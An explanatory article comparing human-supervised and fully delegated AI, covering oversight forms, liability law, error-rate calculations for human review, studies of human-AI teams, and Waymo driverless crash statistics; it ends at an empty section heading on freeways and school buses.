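# Safety and liability when AI acts alone and when a human supervises it

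## What is the difference between supervised and autonomous AI, and what does liability law do?

An AI system can help a person with a task, do the task while a person checks it, or do it with nobody checking. The choice affects how often harm occurs and who has to pay for it. Doctors, drivers and software developers already face this choice in their daily work. Lawyers in England, the European Union and the United States are working out how liability rules that predate AI apply to the resulting harm.

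Prescription renewals illustrate the difference between supervised and fully delegated AI. A patient who has taken the same blood-pressure tablet for two years asks for another three months' supply. When an unaided human does the task, meaning a person working without AI, a doctor looks at the latest blood tests, checks for other medicines that might interact with the tablet, and issues the renewal. In a supervised task, software reads the record and proposes or prepares the renewal, and a doctor reviews it, approves it or can stop it before it takes effect. In a fully delegated task, the software sends the renewal to the pharmacy, and no person reviews it or could stop it in time.

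Suppose the patient has recently started a second medicine that is dangerous to combine with the first, and the renewal goes through anyway. The injury is the same in all three arrangements, but different people could have prevented it.

Whether an arrangement is safer depends on what it is compared with. A doctor who checks the software's renewals may make fewer mistakes than a doctor working alone, but more than the software would make by itself. The outcome depends on the share of the software's errors that the doctor notices and corrects (the catch rate) and the share of its correct outputs that the doctor wrongly changes (the false override rate).

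### Forms of supervision

Supervision covers several different jobs. Engineers and lawyers often describe a human as "in the loop" or "on the loop", but they use both phrases loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, instead ask whether the system would produce its output if the person did nothing. The person is a gate if the system needs them to act before it produces the output, and a switch if the system would produce it anyway but the person can still block or change it.

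When the AI only advises, a person must approve each action. The software might list a patient's test results and suggest renewing a prescription, but the doctor decides and writes it. Baum and Laux add that a doctor who reads the record before looking at the suggestion forms a separate opinion. This makes her a more independent check than a doctor who sees only the software's summary, even though both sign the same form, because any omission in the summary carries over into the decision.

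Approval before each action leaves more of the work to the AI. The software prepares the whole prescription renewal, but nothing reaches the pharmacy until the doctor clicks to approve it, however routine the clicking becomes.

Under monitoring with power to stop, the software acts unless a person intervenes. It might hold each renewal for ten minutes and then send it unless a doctor watching the screen cancels it. An influential older scale of automation put approval and a time-limited veto at adjacent levels, 5 and 6, but Baum and Laux see a difference in kind between them. If the doctor is called away for an hour, for example, the approval system issues no renewals, while the veto system issues all of them.

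Review afterwards is the form of oversight most likely to mislead. Suppose a doctor checks the week's AI prescription renewals for mistakes every Friday. The doctor may phone a patient at risk or spot a pattern that the developer can fix, but the pharmacy has already dispensed the tablets renewed earlier in the week. For Baum and Laux, the test is whether the person can intervene before the individual output takes effect, however long that takes. If the software held all the renewals until the Friday session, each would be a supervised task. Because it sends them out at once, the review can change only later renewals, and each of the week's renewals is fully delegated, even though the clinic could truthfully advertise that doctors review every one. The distinction matters in Utah, where a pilot of AI prescription renewals provides for doctors to review the first 250 patients in real time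 and the next 1,000 retrospectively, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

People can also set limits before the AI starts. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, consider a research-group leader whose AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step work by itself) handles dozens of letters and appointments an hour. The agent would be of little use if the leader had to approve each one. The paper proposes that the leader write down rules, values and conditions for referring a matter back, then inspect the results and revise the rules. A clinic could do the same by letting the software renew only certain drugs, forbidding it to change doses, and having it refer every patient with a new medicine to a doctor. Renewals that go to a doctor are supervised, while those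 within the limits are fully delegated, though much safer than they would be without limits. Baum and colleagues regard such limits as a real form of human oversight, arguably in line with the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. That may well be right about the system as a whole, but the limits don't put anyone in a position to stop a particular renewal that harms a patient.

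The same software can run under different forms of supervision, however capable it is. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers intend it to work without the user's involvement. They describe five levels, each with a different role for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The same agent, with the same model and tools, could run at any of these levels. By this definition, a program that can only do arithmetic but runs all day unwatched has more autonomy than a very capable agent that must consult its user before every step. A clinic could therefore use one renewal system with a doctor's approval on weekdays and without a doctor at weekends.

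### The driving levels

Driving has the best-known formal version of this scale. SAE International, a large association of engineers, grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full, on any road a person could manage) in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) calls this the prevalent classification but reports a gap between its terms and what drivers, manufacturers and policymakers understand by them. The boundary between supervised and fully delegated driving falls among Levels 2, 3 and 4.

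At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises the whole time. The driver must watch the road and deal with whatever the system misses, because a Level 2 system cannot recognise or respond to some events. In this form of supervision, the human monitors the system and has the power to stop it.

At Level 3, the system does all of the driving, but only under conditions the manufacturer has set, such as slow stop-and-go traffic on a freeway. The person behind the wheel does not have to supervise, but must be ready to take over when the system requests it or when something in the car obviously breaks. At Level 4, the person is a passenger, because the system also handles its own failures and the end of its permitted conditions. If the person is asleep when the freeway ends, the car brings itself to what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, for instance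 by stopping at the roadside.

Level 3 falls between supervised and autonomous AI. Until the car issues a request to take over, nobody has to watch the road, so nobody can be relied on to stop a bad manoeuvre, and each manoeuvre is in effect fully delegated. After the request, the person has to act. To classify a Level 3 crash, an investigator would need to know whether the car had issued a request and how many seconds it left for a response.

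A level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so a single car may have several. Someone might drive to the motorway unaided, switch on a Level 4 feature there, and take the wheel again at the exit. Different kinds of supervision can also apply within the same minute. Baum and Laux imagine a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes (approval), picks its own route unless the driver overrides it (veto), and brakes in an emergency faster than any person could react (full delegation). The useful question is therefore how the manoeuvre that caused the harm was supervised, not whether the car was "autonomous" on that trip.

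SAE International cautions that its levels of driving automation describe the role the design assigns to a person, regardless of what the person actually does. A driver who stops watching the road still has the driver's role. SAE also cautions that these roles are technical and do not determine who is legally responsible.

### Who can be liable, and on what grounds

AI systems have no legal personality, the status that lets people and companies hold rights and owe duties, so nobody can sue or prosecute one. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that proposes law reform in England and Wales, concludes that a victim must find a person or company to hold responsible for the system. Legislators could in theory grant AI systems personality, but Giuffrida (2019) points out in *Liability for AI Decision-Making* that this would defeat its own purpose unless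 the system had assets to pay damages.

The obvious candidates for liability over the dangerous renewal are the developer that built the software, the deployer that put it to use (here the clinic), the supervisor who was expected to check it (the doctor), and the supervisor's employer, which will often be the clinic again. Real cases may involve more parties. The Law Commission describes a diagnostic system in which one company supplies the underlying model, another the training data and a third the surrounding software. It thinks the healthcare provider is likely to owe the patient a duty of care, but finds the duties of the companies further up the chain much less clear. If the clinic fully delegated the renewal, there is no supervisor to sue, but the people who decided not to have one could still be sued.

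The patient's lawyer then needs a legal ground. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a non-binding statement on how English private law applies to harm from AI. *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, an account of the statement by the law firm Pinsent Masons, separates duties people take on, mainly by contract, from duties the law imposes, mainly through negligence.

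Contract law makes a party liable for breaking its promises to the other party. The developer may have promised the clinic a certain accuracy, or the clinic may have accepted a cap on what the developer pays if things go wrong. The patient is usually not a party to that agreement, and the clinic cannot use it to escape its own duties. The law firm Burges Salmon notes in its account of the taskforce's statement that an NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals in England, cannot shift its duty to patients onto the developer.

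Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The patient must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and broke it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable kind of harm. In the supervised case, the patient might prove that the doctor approved the renewal without opening the record. In the fully delegated case, the patient might argue that the clinic never tested the software on patients who take several medicines. According to Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on AI agents, courts judge reasonable care by industry standards, research and official guidance, so the level of care required rises as knowledge of the risks improves.

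Foreseeability may not be a major obstacle to a negligence claim. The Law Commission explains that even a very small risk can be foreseeable, and that nobody needs to have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. For example, a harmful combination of drugs is an obvious risk of renewing prescriptions, whatever happened inside the software. Carelessness is harder to prove, because it can be very difficult to establish why an AI system produced a particular output. If everyone took reasonable care, the patient has no claim in negligence.

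Under strict liability, a defendant is liable whether or not it took care, so the victim does not have to prove carelessness. Interface says this rule is usual for abnormally dangerous activities, and suitable where it is clear who should be held responsible but too hard for the victim to prove a lack of care. If legislators imposed it on clinics that delegate renewals to AI, the clinic would pay for harm from the dangerous combination even if testing had been faultless.

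Product liability makes a manufacturer or seller liable for harm caused by a defective product, often strictly. Shrestha, in *Nature, Nurture, or Neither?*, sets out three kinds of defect in American law. The renewal software would have a design defect if a reasonable alternative design, such as one that checked pharmacy records for new medicines, would have reduced the foreseeable risk. It would have a manufacturing defect if this clinic's copy departed from the intended design, for example because its drug list was corrupted. It would have a warning defect if the developer knew that the software had no access to prescriptions from other clinics and did not disclose this. A wrong renewal does not by itself prove any of these defects. Product liability might not apply to the software in the first place, because American law has traditionally treated software as a service and not a product,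 at least as of 2019, when Giuffrida wrote.

Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong, most often an employer for an employee's. If a doctor on the clinic's staff carelessly approves the renewal, the clinic must pay even if its managers did nothing wrong. Burges Salmon reports that vicarious liability does not extend to AI systems, although an employer is liable for an employee's wrongful use of one. When a clinic replaces the doctor who checks renewals with unsupervised software, the patient loses this route to compensation and has to show that the clinic itself was at fault or find some other ground.

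Comparative fault divides the loss according to each party's share of the blame. If a court put 60 per cent of the blame on the developer and 40 per cent on the clinic, they would split the damages in the same proportions. The patient's own conduct counts too, for example if the patient wrongly told the software that there were no new medicines. English lawyers call the patient's share contributory negligence. According to the taskforce's statement, quoted by Pinsent Masons, it can reduce the damages but never extinguish the claim.

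### What liability is for

Giuffrida writes that American tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, mainly aims to compensate victims and deter future harm. According to Shrestha, deterrence works because defendants who want to avoid paying take more care, spend money on safety, or give up the harmful activity. The Law Commission also uses the purposes of liability to judge possible "liability gaps", cases in which AI causes harm and nobody is liable. It says that plenty of harm caused by people leads to no liability either, and that a gap calls for reform only where it defeats those purposes.

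Who pays the injured patient matters little for compensation, provided the payer has money or insurance, but it matters a great deal for deterrence. A developer that has to pay has a reason to repair the interaction check for every clinic at once. A clinic that has to pay may buy better software or give its doctors more time for each renewal. A doctor who has to pay can at most check more carefully, and how much harm that prevents depends on how many of the software's errors a careful doctor can catch.

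## When does a human supervisor reduce an AI's errors, and when does one add to them?

A supervised task has fewer errors than a fully delegated one only if the supervisor's corrections outnumber the mistakes the supervisor adds.

Suppose the renewal software gets a share *a* of renewals wrong, and the doctor checking them has a catch rate *d* and a false override rate *f*. The doctor misses a share 1 − *d* of the wrong renewals, which leaves *a*(1 − *d*) errors. The correct renewals make up 1 − *a* of the total, and the doctor spoils a share *f* of them, which adds (1 − *a*)*f*. The supervised task therefore has an error rate of

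*a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

This is lower than *a* only when *ad* is greater than (1 − *a*)*f*. Solving for *a* gives the threshold above which supervision helps:

*a* > *f* / (*d* + *f*)

Suppose a doctor catches half of the software's errors (*d* = 0.5) and wrongly changes 3% of its correct renewals (*f* = 0.03). Working unaided, the same doctor would get 15% of renewals wrong. If the software errs on 10%, 100 of every 1,000 renewals start out wrong. The doctor corrects 50 of them and wrongly changes 27 of the other 900, leaving 77 wrong. That 7.7% error rate is lower than the software's 10% alone and the doctor's 15% alone.

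If the developer then cuts the software's error rate to 2%, the doctor corrects 10 of the 20 wrong renewals but wrongly changes about 29 of the 980 right ones. The supervised error rate is 3.9%, almost double the software's own rate, though still far below the unaided doctor's 15%. This doctor's checking reduces errors only when the software's own error rate is above a threshold of 0.03/0.53, or about 5.7%. A clinic that never measured the software by itself would see its error rate fall from 15% to 7.7% and then to 3.9%, and could easily credit the doctor's checking for the whole improvement.

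As the software improves, the supervisor has to become more reluctant to overrule it. When the software errs on 2% of renewals and the doctor catches half of those errors, supervision reduces errors overall only if the doctor wrongly changes fewer than about 1% of the correct renewals. If the doctor still catches half the errors but the software errs on only one in 1,000 renewals, the limit falls to about one in 2,000.

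The formula assumes that the doctor corrects every error they catch, and that every false override produces an error. Both assumptions hold when there are only two possible answers, such as renewing or refusing. When there are more, a doctor may catch a wrong dose but replace it with another wrong one, or may harmlessly swap one acceptable drug for another. The formula also holds *d* and *f* constant as the software improves. This probably overstates the benefit of supervision, because people tend to check a reliable system less carefully.

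Measured values can be worse than those in the example. *EduPanel* (2026), an evaluation of an AI that rates teaching videos, reports that experts caught 44% of the errors planted in the AI's ratings and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ones. If experts with those rates changed every rating they flagged, their review would help only if the AI erred more than about 18.5% of the time. But the experts often recognised a bad rating without revising their own, and errors noticed but left uncorrected do not count towards *d*.

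In a lie-detection experiment reported in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who saw the judgments of a model with 90% accuracy were only 76% accurate. To end up 14 points below the model, they must have overturned at least 16% of its correct judgments, and more if they also corrected some of its mistakes.

A supervisor who redoes the task gains nothing from the AI. Suppose a doctor with a 15% error rate ignores the software and chooses between two possible answers. The doctor catches 85% of the software's errors but also overturns 15% of its correct outputs, so the final error rate is 15% however good the software is. To make fewer errors than either would alone, the doctor has to accept most of the software's outputs and overrule it mainly where it is wrong.

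### Rare but serious errors

A simple count of errors gives a fatal drug combination the same weight as a day's delay. Weighting each error by the harm it does can reverse the conclusion about whether a human supervisor helps.

In the example of the software that gets 20 renewals in 1,000 wrong, suppose that 19 of the errors are minor, such as a wrong quantity of tablets, and that one combines two drugs dangerously and does 100 times as much harm as a minor error. If each minor error and each false override counts as one unit of harm, the software alone does 119 units. If the doctor catches half of the errors of each kind, the expected harm falls to about 89 units: 50 from the dangerous combination, 9.5 from the minor errors and about 29 from false overrides. The doctor cuts the expected harm by a quarter, even though the number of errors nearly doubles.

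Whether supervision helps now depends on the share of dangerous renewals the doctor catches. If the doctor catches only a tenth of them, the total rises to about 129 units, and the clinic would do better to let the software run unsupervised. The break-even point is about 20%. False overrides can also be serious, for example if the doctor wrongly stops a blood thinner, and they would then need a heavier weight too.

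There is some evidence that people spot bigger errors more easily. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 29% of planted errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. But a harmful error isn't always easy to see. A dangerous prescription renewal can look exactly like a routine one if another clinic prescribed the second medicine.

### Experiments up to 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the best-known evidence on how well AI performs under human supervision. It is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others, and it covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these reported 106 experiments with 370 comparisons (effect sizes). In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw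 the AI's output and then made the final decision, so most of the evidence concerns something close to a supervisor approving or rejecting what the AI produces.

Results from such different tasks were compared using Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. Human-AI combinations did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). They did worse than whichever of the human or the AI was better alone, though by the usual conventions the loss was small (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

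The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Combinations also did worse than the better of the two alone when people had to choose among fixed options (*g* = −0.27), and seemed to do better when they created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). The gain on creative tasks rests on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Approving a prescription is a choice among fixed options.

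One of the pooled studies used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. So for every 100 reviews, people wrongly overruled the AI four more times than they corrected it. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Malone's explanation, in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, is that someone who is better at a task is probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The experiments did not test this directly, but it is plausible, because people who recognise fake reviews little better than chance have little basis for overruling the AI.

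It is debatable how far these results apply to supervision today. Most of the systems were not generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, also notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, analyzed alone, show no clear overall loss or gain.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that most participants had no chance to learn when they could rely on the AI. They reviewed all 74 papers and found that a typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included such feedback. When participants received both feedback and explanations of the AI's outputs, the human and AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.3,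 though the range of uncertainty included zero). When participants received explanations without feedback, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). None of the experiments varied feedback at random, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. If Berger and colleagues are right, the lack of feedback is also a problem for much real supervision, since a doctor, for example, may never hear what became of a prescription renewal.

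A referee raised a different objection, which appears in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. The referee argued that people supervise AI in high-stakes work because they worry about rare failures, and that average performance misses this benefit, since even an error rate of 0.1% can cripple a software system. Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point and added that including people may still be desirable if they reduce the number of rare but very damaging errors. The worked example above shows how much depends on whether they do. An experiment that reports only average accuracy doesn't show how often people catch the errors that matter most.

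### Experiments with generative AI

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the same three researchers' earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers, judge whether they qualify and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 the collection held 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone, and in those, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 without outliers).

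This weakens the objection that the earlier result was due to older technology. But the new collection includes only peer-reviewed papers, so the experiments lag behind the models now in use, and the researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. The results also vary enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular clinic or company.

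Many studies of AI assistance do not show whether the AI would do better alone. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), for instance, reports that an AI tool made reviewers of court cases 6.0% more accurate and more than 25% faster. These gains are a good reason to prefer assisted reviewers to unassisted ones, but they do not show that the tool needs a reviewer.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence for combining people and AI. It analyses the answers 667 people gave to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%, and the two together did better than either. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and even a model that scored only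 39% alone raised it by 16 points. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they cannot have been merely copying its answers.

Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an older dataset of 1,621 people, some of whom received a fixed AI recommendation with an explanation and could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than those who worked without it, because the bad advice had turned some correct answers into errors.

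Giving a doctor a finished prescription and an approval button is more like providing the fixed recommendation than allowing the conversation. Supervision might therefore improve if the doctor could ask the software why the prescription didn't account for a blood test. The gains may be smaller with today's models, which are much stronger than GPT-4o and make fewer errors that a conversation could correct.

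*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports far less to gain from combining human and AI answers with a newer model, GPT-5-mini. The questions tested knowledge, factual accuracy, understanding of long documents and the detection of deception. The AI alone was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer of several online participants was right 49.9% of the time. Choosing between the human and AI answers according to how confident each was raised accuracy to only 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect way of choosing would have reached only about 78%.

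The researchers also showed people the two answers the AI rated most likely on the questions it was least confident about. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. The help made no significant difference where the AI was wrong, so it didn't make people noticeably better at catching the AI's errors.

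Most of these participants were not specialists in what they were judging. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that people recruited through online piecework sites benefited less from AI than others did. Trials with doctors are a better guide to medicine.

### What lets people and AI complement each other

A person and an AI can do better together than either alone only if they make different mistakes. If a doctor and the software both overlook the same drug interaction, the second check adds nothing. Even when their mistakes differ, someone or something still has to recognise whose answer to use in each case.

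An AI's confidence can help a person choose between its answer and their own, provided it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, show mathematically that a less accurate AI can make a better partner if its confidence better distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. As an extreme example, suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, whatever the kind of case. One AI is also right on 80% of cases but is equally confident about all of them, so its confidence doesn't help the doctor choose between their answers. Another is right on only 70% but always signals when it is wrong. If the doctor uses the second AI's answers on that 70% and their own on the rest, the combined accuracy is 94%.

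Li and Steyvers tested their model on data from 145 people and 20 versions of image-recognition software, all labelling distorted pictures. For each picture, a rule took the answer from whichever partner had the better record at that level of confidence. The observed accuracies closely matched the predicted ones, and some less accurate partners made better pairs than more accurate ones. When the person was much less accurate than the AI, however, the pair's accuracy depended mostly on the AI's. Li and Steyvers cite earlier work showing that two partners can improve on each other only if their accuracies are fairly close.

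A statistical rule made the choice in that test, but a supervisor has to judge each case, which is harder. Splitting the work in advance avoids some of this difficulty. In the 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they describe this as a pattern to test, not proof that the division caused the improvement. In the clinic, the software might check every renewal for interactions while the doctor handled questions about symptoms.

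### Sending only uncertain cases to a person

Selective review applies the same idea to whole cases. The AI handles every case, and a person reviews only those where the AI's confidence is low.

The error formula shows why checking only the software's least confident cases can work when checking everything does not. Suppose again that the software gets 20 of 1,000 renewals wrong, and that the doctor catches half the errors but spoils 3% of the correct renewals. Checking all 1,000 leaves about 39 errors. If the 100 least confident renewals contain 15 of the 20 errors, the error rate in that group is 15%, well above the 5.7% threshold at which review starts to help. Checking only those 100 leaves about 10 errors among them and 5 among the other 900. The total of 15 is lower than with either full review or no review. Checking the other 900 as well would correct two or three errors and create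 about 27.

Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, describe a system for yes-or-no decisions with two cut-off scores. It accepts cases that score above the upper cut-off, rejects those below the lower one, and sends those in between to a person. In their simulations, having people review more cases brought diminishing benefits beyond a certain point.

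*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an experiment on checking factual claims, improved accuracy by sending people only the claims on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. Across all claims, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and people 75.1%. Combining them raised accuracy to 89.3%, because people did better than the AI on the low-confidence claims, getting 71.3% right compared with the AI's 60.5%. Based on these figures, people handled only about 15% of the claims.

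Selective review fails when the AI is about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. This was true of GPT-5-mini, which is partly why Xu and colleagues gained so little from selective review.

How much human work selective review requires is the subject of Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*. The researchers, most of them at the company Scale AI, tested 16 AI agents on 750 audits of hospital records. One audit asks, for example, whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave an answer and a confidence score, and cases below a cut-off went to a clinician. If *c* is the share of cases accepted without review, *s* the success rate among them and *h* the success rate of human review, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

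*cs* + (1 − *c*)*h*

Two of the agents, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a clinician, while Sonnet 5 had to send only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The published figures imply that about 84% of Sonnet 5's unreviewed answers were right, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's.

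The amount of review looks large for such a small improvement because the test is strict. The researchers chose each cut-off on half of the cases, aiming five points above the target, and then required statistical confidence that the arrangement would reach 76% on the other half. The estimated reliability was therefore higher than the target, at about 86% for Sonnet 5 and 83% for GPT-5.4.

Comparing agents at a single target can also mislead. An agent that uses only a few distinct confidence scores has few possible cut-offs, so it may have to send people many more cases than the target requires. Gemini 3.1 Pro used just five scores and met the target only by sending every case to a clinician.

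The larger weakness is that no clinician reviewed any cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that human review would succeed 90% of the time, so no agent could exceed 90% reliability, and to meet a target of 85%, every agent had to send more than 90% of cases to a person. The assumption may be too generous, since the cases an AI is uncertain about are often hard for people too. In the fact-checking experiment, people's accuracy fell from 75.1% overall to 71.3% on the claims sent to them. With Sonnet 5, clinicians would need to succeed on only about 68% of the cases they received to meet the target, compared with about 81% with GPT-5.4. An agent that is better at identifying its likely mistakes therefore needs less human review, and the target can be met even if that review is less accurate.

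As with limits set in advance, the AI alone decides the cases that never reach a person. With Sonnet 5, that would be about 70% of audits, and roughly one in six of those would be wrong.

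## What does driving show about driverless cars and cars a human must supervise?

Driving provides the largest real-world record of AI working without a supervisor. Most of that record comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, whose Level 4 cars drive with nobody at the wheel. Other research covers the Level 2 systems in private cars, which a driver must supervise. Researchers have compared both with ordinary human driving, but they cannot use the published data to compare a driverless car with the same car under supervision.

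### Waymo's own figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. That is about three serious crashes instead of 58, and about 180 injury crashes instead of about 1,020. The counts include crashes that other drivers caused.

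Waymo estimates human drivers' crash rates from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on surface streets, leaving out freeways, where its own cars have driven few miles. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes because when two human drivers collide, both vehicles' miles are in the total. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so counting crashes would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

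The next step adjusts for location, because dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. If Waymo's cars drive half their miles downtown, the downtown crash rate gets half the weight in the benchmark.

Finally, Waymo corrects for crashes that people never report. Federal researchers estimate that the police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes, whereas driverless-car companies must report even minor ones to the regulator. Waymo therefore raises human drivers' injury-crash rate by nearly half. Without this correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't apply the correction to serious injuries, so it doesn't affect the 95% figure.

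An earlier peer-reviewed analysis of 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), used the same approach. The largest reduction, 96%, was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. In the latest figures, the reduction was only 48% for injury crashes where one vehicle runs into the back of another. This may be because many of those crashes involve a human driver hitting a Waymo from behind, which the Waymo can do little to prevent.

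### The independent estimate

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, published its own estimate in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The study covers crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. The researchers read the companies' descriptions of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Of 736 crashes involving automated cars from all companies, they counted 159 as reportable, including doubtful cases. Waymo's cars had 64 of those 159 crashes while driverless.

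Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Its rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

| Area | Teoh and colleagues: police-reportable crashes | Teoh and colleagues: injury crashes | Waymo: injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 68% lower | 81% lower | 82% lower |
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 81% lower | 71% lower |
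| San Francisco | 35% lower | 76% lower | 90% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 77% lower | 65% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher | No Waymo injury crashes | 84% lower |

The 68% and 82% figures differ mainly because the 68% includes crashes that damaged only property. For injury crashes alone, the overall estimates are almost identical, although the researchers reached them differently. Teoh and colleagues did not correct for unreported human crashes, but they left out minor injuries in Waymo crashes that a person probably wouldn't have reported.

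Much of the gap in San Francisco comes from which human drivers were chosen for comparison. Waymo's cars then drove mostly within the dense city, while Teoh and colleagues compared them with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland. Their human benchmark was 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's is 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for only a small part of that difference. Waymo's weighting comes closer to showing what would happen if its car replaced a human driver on the same street, so the 35% figure probably understates the benefit, though the weighting relies on more modelling.

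The Austin result is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 crashes over that distance, so one fewer crash would have changed the result from 4% higher than the human rate to 48% lower. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin.

The two estimates agree, which is reassuring about the statistics, but both rely on Waymo's own mileage figures and on crash reports that the companies file. If Waymo had misreported either, both estimates would be wrong.

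### Limits of the crash comparison

The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so Waymo's cars may be much safer than the average driver but have a smaller advantage, or none, over a sober and attentive one. The age of the human-driven cars seems to matter less. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90% fewer than recent models.

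Waymo's cars and the human drivers may also have driven in different conditions. Nearly half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues had no data on miles driven by speed limit, so they could not tell how much of Waymo's low injury rate was due to slower streets.

Driverless cars also travel empty between passengers. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes, nobody was in the car to be injured. Empty cars can't explain most of the safety gain, because Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which any airbag went off, and its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. But empty trips add traffic. If a taxi drove one empty mile for every mile with a passenger, an 82% reduction per mile would become a 64% reduction per passenger trip, compared with a private car that made no empty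 trips.

Fatal crashes are too rare to compare with confidence. Human drivers in the IIHS data had about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or about one per 50 million miles. Waymo had none in the 50 million miles it drove, but that could easily be luck. At the same rate, human drivers would have had about six over 271.3 million miles, and Waymo could have had at most one for the difference to be statistically clear. Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too small.

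The results also do not extend to other companies. Teoh and colleagues found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars and 10 involving Zoox cars, but could not calculate crash rates because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Cruise ended driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

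### Problems on freeways and near school buses

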